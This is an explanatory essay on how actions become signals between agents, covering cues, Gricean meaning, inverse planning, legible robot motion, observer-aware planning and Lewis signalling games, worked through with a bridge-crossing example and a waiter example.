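# Communicating through actions: how observed behaviour becomes two-way signalling

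## What counts as communicating by acting

An agent communicates through action when it conveys information by what it does, instead of or alongside what it says. People do this in traffic, in team sports and at work. Other animals do it too, and researchers look for it in robots and software agents. Almost any behaviour informs someone who is watching, so it is hard to distinguish communication from behaviour that merely informs. The example of two drivers at a narrow bridge can illustrate the terms.

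### Two drivers at a bridge

A van approaches a one-lane bridge from the north and a car approaches from the south. The drivers cannot talk. Each knows whether he or she intends to cross first, but the other cannot observe that intention directly. Information that one agent has and another cannot directly observe is called private information.

If the van driver flashes his headlights, he is communicating explicitly, which means sending a message through a channel or code that exists for that purpose. He is also relying on a convention, a pairing of signal and meaning that works because both sides expect it. Other pairings would work as well, and some drivers flash to say "after you" while others flash to say "I am coming through". If he only lets his driving inform her, the communication is implicit. It conveys information through actions that also serve a practical purpose, without a dedicated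 message channel.

Suppose he slows down because of a pothole, without thinking about the car. She sees the van slowing and crosses. His slowing is a cue, which is behaviour (or a trace of it) that informs an observer although nobody produced it to inform. Her crossing is a response, which is whatever an observer does because of a cue or signal. She may have used inverse planning, which is inferring a goal by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. If she concluded that he was being courteous, she predicted his behaviour correctly despite being wrong about his goal.

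A week later somebody has filled the pothole, but the van driver still brakes, fifty metres early, so that the other driver will see him giving way. His braking is now a signal, meaning behaviour that an agent produces, by intention, learning or selection, because of its effect on an observer who reads it. It is also a legible action, one chosen so that an observer can infer its goal early and correctly. If the other driver only reads the signal and drives on, the signalling is one-way.

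She might reply by edging forward to show that she accepts, or by staying put to decline, and he then holds his place or lets off the brake accordingly. Each driver's action now depends on what the other has just done, which is called contingency. Contingency in both directions makes a feedback loop, whether or not either side acts to inform the other. Two drivers who both brake, both start and both brake again are in a feedback loop but may not be telling each other anything. In two-way communication, each side acts partly to be read and adjusts its actions to what it reads.

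Finally, each may know that the other is interpreting their actions. He knows that she takes his braking as an offer, she knows that he knows it, and so on. If this series never ends, philosophers call it common knowledge. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* traces the idea to David Lewis, who gave it a critical role in explaining how people arrive at conventions.

The four stages are cue, signal, reply and mutual awareness. This ordering is meant for comparing studies and is not an established theory. Nobody has shown that agents must pass through the stages in this order, and a single meeting at a bridge can start at a middle stage or return to an earlier one.

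Ritualisation is the change of a practical movement into a signal because others already respond to it. For example, if drivers already respond to early braking, the van driver may come to exaggerate it, until the dip of the bonnet matters more than the loss of speed. The vehicles may also have no people in them. A program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools or makes moves in a game, rather than only writing text to a user.

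### What the action and the reaction are for

Biologists usually distinguish signals from cues by function, so they don't need to establish what an animal intends. Scott-Phillips (2010), in *The evolution of communication*, counts an action as a signal when it causes a reaction and both the action and the reaction are, in his word, "designed" for that purpose. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives a closely related definition with three conditions: the act affects the behaviour of other organisms, it evolved because of those effects, and it works because the receiver's response evolved to be affected by it. If only one side is designed for the interaction, the result is a cue or coercion. Smit's example of a cue is a predator's height, which frightens other animals but did not evolve to do so. His example of coercion is a push, which moves another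 animal even though its body has no adaptation for responding to pushes. *Why language really is not a communication system* adds a fourth case, accidents, in which neither the action nor the reaction exists for the sake of the other.

| | Her reaction exists to respond to such actions | Her reaction does not |
|---|---|---|
| **His action exists to affect her** | Communication: he brakes early, she reads it and goes | Coercion: he shoves her car backwards with his bumper |
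| **His action does not** | Cue: he slows for a pothole, she goes | Accident: his load slips off and knocks her car aside |

The table describes one action and one reaction, so two-way communication must fit the top left cell twice, once with the van driver as the source and once with the car driver.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected to the scheme in Cognition and Culture's *Key notions in the study of communication*, arguing that nothing restricts it to communication. Two yeast cells that mate each behave in a way designed for the other, so they would qualify as a perfect case. Elephant dung would be a "cue" to the beetle that eats it. Scott-Phillips replied that the test is whether each half is designed for its role in the interaction. When a bird spares the harmless Viceroy butterfly because it looks like the poisonous Monarch, the bird's reaction is designed for Monarchs, so the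 Viceroy's wing pattern counts as coercion, which Sperber would rather call manipulation. Sperber accepted the clarification but kept his objection because mating yeast cells still qualify.

He seems to be right, and the repair he wanted is modest. The observer's reaction has to result from what they perceive and whatever they infer from it. When a car moves because a bumper pushed it, no one has read a signal. This is why the definition of a signal above includes an observer "who reads it".

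Even biologists disagree about how to define communication. Smit points out that the functional definition never mentions information. Carazo and Font, in *Putting information back into biological communication*, report that the lack of consensus has led some authors to doubt whether any definition is possible.

### Meaning something by an action

A philosopher would ask whether the van driver meant anything by braking. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the word. When we say that spots mean measles, we can't add "but he hasn't got measles" without contradiction, and Grice called this natural meaning. Non-natural meaning requires someone who means something by the sign, and that person can be wrong. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats.

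Grice then looked for what the second kind requires, using mostly actions as examples. A man who leaves another's handkerchief at a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but he means nothing by the handkerchief because he hopes to hide that intention. Being open about the intention is not enough either. A child who feels faint lets her mother see how pale she is, and may be happy for her mother to notice that she is doing so. Grice called such cases "deliberately and openly letting someone know" and distinguished them from telling.

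Grice compared a photograph with a drawing. If you show Mr X a photograph of his wife with another man, he will be suspicious whatever he thinks of your motives, just as he would be if he had found it by accident. If you show him a drawing of the same scene, his reaction depends on whether he thinks you are informing him or just doodling. So a person means something by an act, roughly, when he intends it to produce an effect in an audience through their recognition of that intention. A policeman who stops a car by waving meets this condition, but one who stops it by standing in the road does not. Grice added that the effect must be within the audience's control, so that recognising the intention gives them a reason and not merely a cause.

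Much of what happens at the bridge is closer to the photograph. If the van driver stops at the mouth of the bridge, the way is clear, and the car driver can go whatever his reason for stopping. If he stops fifty metres back, where stopping has no practical use, she can rely on the stop only if she takes it as meant for her. He might instead have broken down or be reading a map, in which case she would do well to wait. Actions come closest to meeting Grice's condition when, like this second stop, they depart from what the task needs.

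In *The origins of human communication*, Scott-Phillips (2012) described getting a coffee refill by catching the waitress's eye and tilting his cup in a slightly stylised way. People often tilt cups without signalling anything, so he had to show both that the tilt was a signal and that it meant he wanted coffee. He called the first of these "signalling signalhood". To study it, he built the Embodied Communication Game, in which players can communicate only through their movements on a screen.

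Grice's condition seems hard for animals and machines to meet, because it requires intentions about the recognition of intentions. Grice himself denied wanting to fill talk with complicated psychological events. He held that people judge intentions in speech much as they judge them elsewhere, from general usage, context and fit with an obvious purpose. An observer can apply those criteria to a robot, though this leaves open whether a robot that satisfies them has intentions.

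### Practical behaviour that doubles as a message

Many cases fall between the cue and Grice's telling, and the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi has developed a theory of them. In what he calls behavioural implicit communication, a person does something useful and relies on being watched while doing it. The van driver's slowing affects who crosses first, and he also counts on it to inform her. The theory starts from the observer's ability to read behaviour, because slowing has to be a sign of yielding before anybody can use it as a message about yielding.

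Castelfranchi (2016), in *Pretence as deceptive behavioural communication*, warned against confusing communicating by acting with non-verbal communication. A nod or a thumbs-up is non-verbal, but it is a gesture with a settled meaning and serves no other purpose. He also complained that writers confuse signs with messages, and goals as intentions with goals as functions. In his account, pretence exploits communicating by acting. A driver might brake as if to yield, wait for the other car to hesitate and then accelerate across the bridge. The deception works only because other drivers have used the same sign honestly.

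The theory also covers traces of behaviour and machines that interpret them. In *Behavioral Implicit Communication (BIC)*, Castelfranchi, Pezzulo and Tummolini (2010) argued that people can coordinate tacitly with a smart environment (a building or device that adapts to its users) only if it can interpret their actions in terms of their intentions and assumptions.

### Three meanings of "implicit"

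Castelfranchi and his co-authors use "implicit" to mean non-conventional. Implicit communication can be entirely intentional, as long as it doesn't rely on an established code. If drivers on that road came to agree that braking by the oak tree means "after you", their braking would no longer be implicit in this sense, even though it would still slow the van.

In robotics research, the word often means nearly the opposite. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) quotes a definition by the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues, under which implicit communication conveys information that is inherent in behaviour "but which is not deliberately communicated". The pothole example fits this definition, but the early braking doesn't because it is deliberate.

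Grupen and his co-authors wanted to study software agents that learn to chase a target together. They saw that a definition based on intent would commit them to ascribing human-like mental states to the programs, so they defined implicit signals physically, without reference to intent. In the implicit case, a pursuer chooses its move based on its own position, its partner's position and the target's position. In the explicit case, it also receives a message that its partner sent one step earlier. But they class gestures as explicit, non-verbal communication, so an agent that has learned to signal to its partner by wiggling falls outside their subject, even though it has no message channel.

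The choice of definition determines what an experiment with machines can find. Under Breazeal's definition, a robot that slows in order to be understood is no longer communicating implicitly, so the experimenter must first establish whether it is acting deliberately, which its movements alone may not reveal. The physical definition avoids that problem, and anyone with a record of positions can apply it. However, it puts the pothole and the early braking in the same class, because in both cases one vehicle gets information from the other's position.

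A definition based on function falls between the two. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) gave simulated agents lights and the ability to move, without assigning any of them the role of sender or receiver. They measured how far the use of lights depended on the presence of food and how far movement was directed towards lights. They counted communication as present only when both measures were close to 1, so agents that lit up at food did not count as communicating if no others moved towards the lights.

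Under the definitions used for the bridge, behaviour can become a signal through intention, learning or selection. For a trained machine, the evidence is therefore in its history, and the question is whether training would have produced the early braking if no other vehicle had been able to see it.

### Testing each direction

Researchers who train software agents to develop their own signals call the two halves of an exchange positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling when its behaviour varies with its private information in a way an observer could use, and positive listening when its behaviour changes because of what it observed the other agent do.

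*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms signalling and listening, defining them for messages on a dedicated channel. An agent is signalling if its messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. One measure is the mutual information between a message m and the sender's next action a, which is the sum over all pairs of p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]. It is zero when the message does not help to predict the action. A receiver is listening if some message m changes what it goes on to do, so that ‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0. Here π is the receiver's policy, o is its other observations, 0 is an empty message, and the bars measure the distance between the resulting courses of behaviour.

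Lowe and colleagues call these definitions "very loose" and treat both properties as matters of degree. Neither property implies the other. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes that a receiver may ignore the most informative message, and Lowe and colleagues trained agents that did this.

Listening is the harder of the two to measure, because averages can hide it. Suppose the car driver always understands when the van is yielding. On half the days she should go, but on the other half she should wait because an ambulance is coming up behind the van. Over a month, her moves would look unrelated to the van driver's braking. Lowe and colleagues describe a game with the same structure, in which a measure averaged over rounds is zero even though the receiver uses every message. They recommend intervening instead, by changing the message while holding the situation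 fixed and checking whether the receiver's choice changes.

Other writers define listening differently. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a stricter version. *Emergent Language* (2024) does not require a message to affect the listener's actions, so a driver who understands the offer and disregards it has still listened. That matches ordinary usage, but it means a purely behavioural test cannot show whether someone has listened.

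Applying the tests to actions instead of messages raises two difficulties. First, when the action is itself the message, it trivially depends on what the agent does, so the signalling test must check whether the action depends on something hidden, such as the driver's intention to yield. Second, an experimenter who changes the van's movement also changes the road. The car driver may go because she learned something from the van's braking, or because the van is no longer in her way. To isolate reading, the experimenter must compare approaches that leave the bridge equally clear and differ only in what they reveal.

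Two vehicles can pass both tests in both directions without communicating. Each could run a simple program that slows it when its planned route turns off before the bridge and speeds it up whenever the oncoming vehicle slows. Neither vehicle has access to the other's route. Each vehicle's speed varies with its private information and responds to the other's speed, so all four results are positive. Yet the programs produce only cues and together form a feedback loop. If the programs are trained jointly until each exaggerates its slowing because the other then crosses sooner, the slowing becomes a learned signal and the exchange becomes two-way communication. Even then, neither program needs to represent the other as a reader.

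To get evidence of mutual awareness, an experimenter has to change what one driver knows about the other's knowledge while keeping the visible driving the same. The car driver might watch the van in a mirror without the van driver knowing, or she might meet his eye. If he brakes early only when she meets his eye, he is at least sensitive to whether she is watching. But a policy that had only learned to respond to the direction of a face could do the same, so the experimenter would need more tests, such as one where the car driver faces the van but can't see it because the sun is in her eyes.

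## Theory: inferring a goal from actions, and acting so that it can be inferred

The car driver at the bridge may have been using inverse planning when she took the van's slowing for courtesy. Inverse planning is also a starting point for theories of signalling, because an actor who can predict what an observer will infer can choose movements that lead the observer to the right inference.

### From a path back to a goal

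Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that people expect one another to pursue goals efficiently. For each goal an actor might have, the observer works out what an efficient actor would do and compares it with what this actor did. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into probabilities:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two terms for each goal and then scales the results so they add up to 1.

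The term P(actions | goal) needs a model of the actor. Baker and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices that lists the possible situations, the actions open in each, where every action leads and what it costs. If the observer expected the actor always to take the cheapest course, a single wasted step could rule out every goal. They therefore suppose that the actor usually economises but sometimes doesn't. In its simplest form, the assumption is

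P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path for that goal)

where β measures how consistently the actor economises. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and at a high β the actor almost always takes the cheapest. Baker and colleagues apply the rule to one step at a time, weighing each step by the expected cost of what follows. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, apply it to whole paths, which is easier to do by hand.

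Suppose a waiter leaves the kitchen with a tray for either table A, ahead on the left, or table B, ahead on the right. A colleague who will bring the drinks watches him set off and at first thinks the two tables are equally likely. The waiter can walk straight up the middle and turn at the end, or head toward one side immediately. The costs below are for the whole trip, and β is 1.

| Opening move | Cost if bound for A | Cost if bound for B | Probability if bound for A | Probability if bound for B | Colleague's belief in A |
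|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Bend left | 11 | 14 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Bend right | 14 | 11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Going straight is the most likely choice for either table, so the colleague learns nothing from it. Bending left is unlikely if the goal is table A but far less likely if it is table B, and her belief shifts toward A according to the ratio of those two probabilities.

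If the waiter is bound for A, bending left takes one extra unit and raises her belief that he is going there by 0.45. If the benefit to him rises in proportion to her belief, the bend is worthwhile when being understood is worth more than about 2.2 units (1 divided by 0.45). The threshold is 2 units if she goes to the likelier table and tosses a coin when she can't tell. The threshold also depends on how careful she thinks he is. At β = 0.1 she expects him to wander, so the same bend raises her belief only to 0.57, and being understood would have to be worth more than 13 units.

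### How closely people follow the model

To compare the theory with human judgement, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people an animated dot, described as an alien, moving through simple mazes with three marked goals. They paused the animation at various points and asked how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the dot went round a wall that had a gap in it. Viewers then thought it less likely that the dot was heading for the goal it could have reached more quickly through the gap. They did not draw this conclusion when the dot took the same path round a solid wall. As the theory predicts, viewers' interpretation of an action depended on what else the actor could have done.

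A model in which the alien kept one goal throughout correlated at 0.82 with the viewers' average ratings, and a model in which it could change its mind reached 0.97. A crude rule that ignores planning reached 0.96 by taking the goal to be whatever the alien had most recently moved towards. Nearly all of the rule's large errors came from a few trials in which the latest steps suited two goals equally. In those trials, viewers used the earlier part of the path to tell the goals apart, which the rule couldn't do.

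In a second experiment, 16 new participants saw each path up to its last judgement point and judged which goal the alien had had in mind earlier. The changing-goal model's correlation with their judgements was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for the rule and 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. Because the rule did almost as well as the changing-goal model, the high correlations alone are weak evidence for inverse planning. The small set of ambiguous trials and the effect of the gap are better evidence.

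In the first experiment, the best-fitting value of β was 0.5 for the fixed-goal model and 2 for the changing-goal model. An observer who assumes that goals never change has to attribute every detour to carelessness, and so learns less from each step.

### Predictable and legible motion

Observers also reason in the other direction, from a known goal to the actions that should follow. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used inferred goals to predict what an agent would do when its surroundings changed. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses the two directions of inference to distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if it helps an observer who doesn't yet know the goal to infer it, as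 the van's early braking does. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to the difference between a diary, written in one's usual hand, and a note written more carefully because someone else must read it.

Dragan and colleagues score predictability as exp(−cost), so the waiter's straight walk is about 2.7 times as predictable as his bend, though the bend is more legible. The two properties coincide only when the expected path already rules out the other goals, and their experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict.

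Since an observer has to judge while the movement is still going on, Dragan and Srinivasa needed a formula for unfinished paths. Theirs amounts to

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour is the effort spent so far, plus the least effort needed to reach the goal from here, minus the least effort needed to reach it from the start. This is how much effort the observer must assume the actor has wasted if that is the goal. The waiter's left bend is a detour of 1 for table A and 4 for table B, which again gives a probability of 0.95 for table A.

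A path's legibility is then the average belief in the true goal, G*, over the time T that the movement takes:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives early moments more weight, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t. Suppose belief is 0.50 until the path reveals the goal and 0.95 afterwards. If that happens halfway through, the score is 0.61, because the first half carries three quarters of the weight. If it happens after a tenth of the time, the score is 0.86.

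The method for generating legible motion starts with the robot's predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in whichever direction raises its legibility score. With two goals side by side, the path bows outwards, away from the wrong one. Animators teach this technique, which they call exaggeration, but nobody had programmed it into the robot. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since a bend to either side would suggest the goal on that side.

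### Planning with an observer in mind

A legibility score does not specify how to weigh clarity against the rest of a job. *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) includes this trade-off in the planning problem. Its observer-aware Markov decision process adds a set of types, such as the goals or abilities the actor might have, and a rule that turns the history of actions into a belief about the actor's type. The reward for an action can then depend on that belief as well as on the physical situation. The actor attributes this belief to the observer, whose real belief may differ.

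*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) defines the reward as λ × (task reward) + (1 − λ) × (belief reward), with λ between 0 and 1. If the belief reward is the colleague's degree of belief in the right table, the waiter should bend when λ is below about 0.31, which is equivalent to the 2.2-unit threshold.

Changing the belief reward changes the behaviour. A planner that earns reward for the observer's uncertainty will hide its goal, and the waiter can do this with no extra effort by walking straight. To mislead his colleague into thinking he is going to table B when he is going to A, he must bend right. This takes four extra units of effort and is worthwhile only if her mistake is worth more than about 8.8 units to him. She can rely on a bend to the extent that faking one takes more effort than making one honestly.

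Miura and Zilberstein's driving example resembles the bridge. An automated car must pull out round an obstacle while another car approaches. The automated car's speed and position in the lane suggest whether it will yield. It can also flash its headlights, but this carries a penalty, so the planner has to decide how much to communicate through driving and how much through explicit messages.

A maze example shows how the division can work. An agent is heading for a green square, but its path so far is also consistent with a green circle and a blue square. Another green goal lies in a different direction. The agent keeps walking until its movement has made that goal unlikely, then sends "green" followed by "square". If it had sent "green" at the start, the observer would still have had three green goals to choose from.

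This generality makes planning harder to compute, because the value of each step now depends on everything the observer has seen, and the planner can't consider the current situation alone. Miura and Zilberstein report that finding the best plan is PSPACE-hard, which means that computer scientists know no efficient general method and doubt that one exists. In practice, they simulate many possible futures and keep the most promising. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) reduces the computation by rounding the observer's belief to points on a grid. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) extends the framework to observers who see only part of what happens.

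A more serious limit for two-way communication is that the observer is passive, so the theory describes only one-way signalling. Miura and Zilberstein show that their model is a special case of a general model of several interacting agents. The first condition for this reduction is that the observer takes no action and sends no messages. The car in their example plans around the other driver's belief, but in the model that driver never moves over, brakes or flashes back.

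### When it pays a person to signal

Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, propose a similar calculation for people who do something together, such as carrying a table or playing volleyball. They assume that partners try to make the joint action succeed, even if one of them has to work harder. A volleyball player may accept an awkward arm movement so that a teammate can see early which way the pass will go.

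In their model, each action has a usual range of trajectories. To signal, the performer favours trajectories that are likely for the chosen action and unlikely for its alternatives. The performer decides how strongly to signal by weighing the chance that the partner will recognise the action against how far the movements depart from the usual ones. This departure represents effort and awkwardness, and the performer estimates the chance of recognition by simulating the partner's inference.

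In simulations of two reaching movements that began alike and then separated, the signalling version differed from the usual one mainly early on and matched it again near the end. Pezzulo and colleagues also fitted the model to recordings of pairs grasping a bottle together, where only the leader knew whether to take the top or the bottom. The fit was best when the amount of signalling changed during the reach. They suggest that the leader may stop exaggerating once the follower moves confidently, which would mean that the signal depends on the follower's response. But the rising risk of missing the bottle could produce the same pattern, and the model doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

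The theory requires only that the partner recognise the action sooner, not that the partner notice anyone is signalling. It doesn't cover the case in which each partner builds a model of the other, which is left to later work.

### When the observer knows that the actor is signalling

So far the colleague has assumed that the waiter cares only about reaching his table. If he is bending his path for her benefit, that assumption is wrong, although it still leads her to the right table. Researchers sort such cases by level of reasoning. A level-0 actor ignores observers. A level-1 observer interprets behaviour assuming the actor is at level 0, and a level-2 actor plans for a level-1 observer. Miura and Zilberstein use examples only up to level 2, but note that a level-3 observer could allow for the signalling and a level-4 actor could plan for that observer.

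Now suppose that being understood is worth 5 units to the waiter, and that he is otherwise as careful as before. The left bend then has a net cost of 11 − 5 × 0.95, or about 6.2, if he is bound for A, and 14 − 5 × 0.05, or about 13.8, if he is bound for B. The difference has grown from 3 units to 7.5, so a colleague who understands his motives can be more than 99.9 per cent sure that he is going to table A.

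Small movements gain more from a higher-level observer. If he leans slightly to the left, the total cost might be 10.2 for table A and 10.6 for table B. A level-1 colleague would then give table A a probability of only 0.60, but a level-3 colleague would give it 0.80 because she knows that he has a reason to lean.

Each round of this reasoning can only magnify a difference that was already there. If the waiter straightens his collar, which takes the same effort whichever table he is heading for, her belief stays at 0.50 at every level. Such a gesture needs a convention before it can mean anything, and the theory of signalling games addresses how conventions arise.

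To recognise that an actor is signalling, the observer has to consider "wants me to understand" as a possible goal. Inverse planning can accommodate goals of this kind. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, applied it to social goals such as helping or hindering another agent. Pezzulo and colleagues point out that an observer could also compare a movement with the usual range and with the signalling range, and infer that the actor meant to communicate if it fits the signalling range better.

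This comes close to Grice's condition for meaning something by an act, but it falls short of common knowledge because each of these models stops after a finite number of levels.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the observer can act too. A person and a machine both try to bring about what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, which is closely related to inverse planning, recovers an agent's rewards from its behaviour. In the cooperative version, the person also has a reason to care what the machine learns.

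Suppose the waiter's colleague is a robot that will carry the remaining trays to the same table. Each correct delivery is worth 1 unit, and the robot goes to the likelier table, choosing at random if it can't tell. If the waiter walks straight, the robot delivers half the trays correctly on average. If he bends his path, it delivers them all correctly. Bending loses him 1 unit but gains an average of half a unit per tray, so it is worthwhile when at least three trays remain. His best action is then to show the robot which table he means, even though he would walk straight if he were working alone. A robot that assumed he was simply walking to a table would still learn from the bend, but less than it could.

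The solution to such a game is a pair of policies, each of which is best given the other. The robot may do better to wait for a second clue than to set off at once, if a wrong delivery would be worse than the delay. Its movements can also inform the waiter. In the standard version, he sees everything the robot sees and knows how it reasons, so he could work out what it has concluded. A real waiter would have to infer this from which way it turned. If the robot turned early so that he could correct it, and he blocked its path when it was wrong and let it go when it was right, they would be communicating in both directions. The game doesn't guarantee this, because the best pair of policies may be for the waiter to give one clear lesson and for the robot to deliver as taught from then on.

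### What has to be true for the inference to work

All these calculations assume that the observer knows the actor's cost function, meaning how strongly the actor prefers to avoid each possible movement. If the colleague believes that someone has spilt soup in the middle of the room, she will expect a detour whichever table he is serving, and she will learn much less from the left bend. Pezzulo and colleagues assume that the partners share the same internal models of action, which is more plausible for two volleyball players than for a person and a machine. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how their two-armed robot HERB would reach for an object, each imagined a different trajectory and gave a different reason. The remedies they propose include learning the cost function from an observer's own demonstrations and teaching people how the robot moves.

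The observer must also have the right list of goals. If the list contains only two tables, a wider bend in the path always looks like stronger evidence for one of them. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that in a simple two-goal case their optimiser would exaggerate the path endlessly, but a real observer would begin to wonder what the actor was doing.

This can happen quickly in the waiter's case. Suppose his colleague allows a 5 per cent chance that he is going to neither table, in which case he would be equally likely to choose any of five openings: straight, a bend to either side or a very wide swing to either side. A wide swing to the left has a cost of 16 for table A and 22 for table B. If she considered only the tables, seeing this swing would make her 99.8 per cent sure of A. Once she allows for "neither", she is 92 per cent sure that he is going to neither table. With the same allowance,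 an ordinary left bend would still leave her 89 per cent sure of A.

Dragan and Srinivasa deal with the problem by limiting a path's cost. In their tests, people who saw a robot far exceed the limit were more likely to think it was heading for neither object. The limit keeps the robot to paths where the model works, but it doesn't add the goals that the model leaves out.

A shorter list of alternatives also causes trouble for the signaller. Pezzulo and colleagues simulated three actions and found that the best signal depended on which alternative the partner had in mind, so a signaller who guesses the wrong alternative may stop signalling too soon. They suggest that when there are too many alternatives to consider, the signaller can make the action less variable or stress its distinctive features, as when someone says "hoooouse" in a noisy room.

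Finally, both sides must reason to matching depths. If a waiter leans slightly, expecting a level-3 colleague to be 80 per cent sure of his goal, a level-1 colleague will be only 60 per cent sure. The opposite mismatch produces false confidence. If he drifts left without meaning to signal, a colleague who expects signals will be 80 per cent sure when the evidence supports only 60. She may also misread the absence of a signal. If there is a third table straight ahead, she will take a straight walk to mean that table, because she expects a waiter heading for A or B to curve his path, but a waiter who never thought about her could be heading for any of the three. How deeply people reason about being watched, and what happens when a robot misjudges it, are empirical questions.

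## Theory: how signals and responses come to depend on each other

It is hard to see how the waiter and his colleague could start a convention about what straightening his collar means, because sending the signal and being ready to respond to it are each useless without the other. Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues (2012), in *How do communication systems emerge?*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem.

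### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis set out a version of the problem in 1969. One player, the sender, learns which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and then picks an act. Each state has one right act. Both players get a payoff if the receiver picks it, and neither does otherwise. Sending a signal has no direct effect on the payoffs, and the signals start without any meaning.

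Suppose the waiter is about to serve table A or table B. He can straighten his collar or tap his tray, and his colleague then takes the drinks to one of the tables. Two codes work perfectly: collar for A and tray for B, or the reverse. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own rule. In another equilibrium, he gestures at random and she ignores him. She gains nothing by watching random gestures, and he has no reason to make them informative while she ignores them. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) calls this "babbling".

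According to *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Lewis assumed that the players choose their rules rationally and with common knowledge of their situation. This is a lot to assume about players who can't yet communicate. The philosopher Brian Skyrms replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning, in which the results of past behaviour gradually change the rules.

### Learning from success

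Argiento and colleagues study a very simple form of learning. In our example, it works as if the waiter had one urn for each table, each holding one "collar" ball and one "tray" ball. He draws from the urn for the table he is serving and makes the gesture on the ball. His colleague has one urn for each gesture, each holding one ball for table A and one for table B. She draws from the urn for the gesture she saw and goes to the table on the ball. Both then put their balls back. If she went to the right table, each of them adds another ball of the kind they drew to the same urn. If she didn't, they change nothing. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) point out in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that the players needn't realise they are in a communication game.

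At first she goes to the right table half the time. Suppose that in the first round he is serving table A, straightens his collar, and she goes to A. His urn for A now holds two collar balls and one tray ball, and her collar urn holds two balls for A and one for B. The next time he serves table A, their chance of success is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) ≈ 0.61

The first product covers the case where he straightens his collar, and the second covers the case where he taps his tray and she has to guess. When he serves table B he still gestures at random, but the collar now inclines her towards the wrong table. Their chance of success is

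(1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) ≈ 0.42

The average has risen only from 0.50 to 0.51, because most of the gain at table A comes at the expense of table B.

However, the first success also affects which gesture is likely to work for table B. When he next serves B, the chance that he taps his tray and she goes to the right table is 1/4, compared with 1/6 for the collar. Their first success at B is therefore 1.5 times as likely to come from the tray as from the collar. Success with the tray would complete a code, while success with the collar would cancel what they had learned.

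| Successes so far | Chance of success, table A | Chance of success, table B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A by collar | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| A by collar, B by tray | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| A by collar, B by collar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A formula that follows from Argiento and colleagues' calculations gives the average directly. Let a and b be the numbers of collar and tray balls in the waiter's urn for table A, and c and d the same numbers in his urn for table B. His colleague's urns contain matching numbers, since the two always add balls together. Then

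average success = 1/2 + (ad − bc)² ÷ [2(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The term ad − bc is zero when he uses the same mix of gestures for both tables, and it grows in size as the mixes diverge. The formula squares this term, so the average can't fall below one half, whichever code the players are drifting towards.

Argiento and colleagues prove that, with two equally likely states, the players' success rate approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. If they start with one ball per option, each of the two perfect codes is equally likely to emerge. Early progress is fairly quick in simulations reported by LaCroix (2020) in *Complex Signals*, where the average success rate reached about 80 per cent after 100 rounds and 90 per cent after 300.

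### When learning stalls

If nine orders in ten are for table A, the colleague can be right 90 per cent of the time by always going there, whatever the waiter does. Argiento and colleagues' simulations suggested that urn learning can produce this habit. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) reports a proof of the same outcome for the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies spread when they do better than average.

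Learning can also stall when there are more than two states, even if all are equally likely. Suppose there are three tables and the waiter can also nod. He might come to straighten his collar for both A and B, and to use the tray and the nod interchangeably for C. His colleague goes to C when she sees either of those, and guesses between A and B when she sees the collar. They succeed two thirds of the time, and neither can improve on that by changing alone. If he starts nodding for B, she will go to C. If she starts reading a nod as B, she will go to the wrong table whenever he nods for C.

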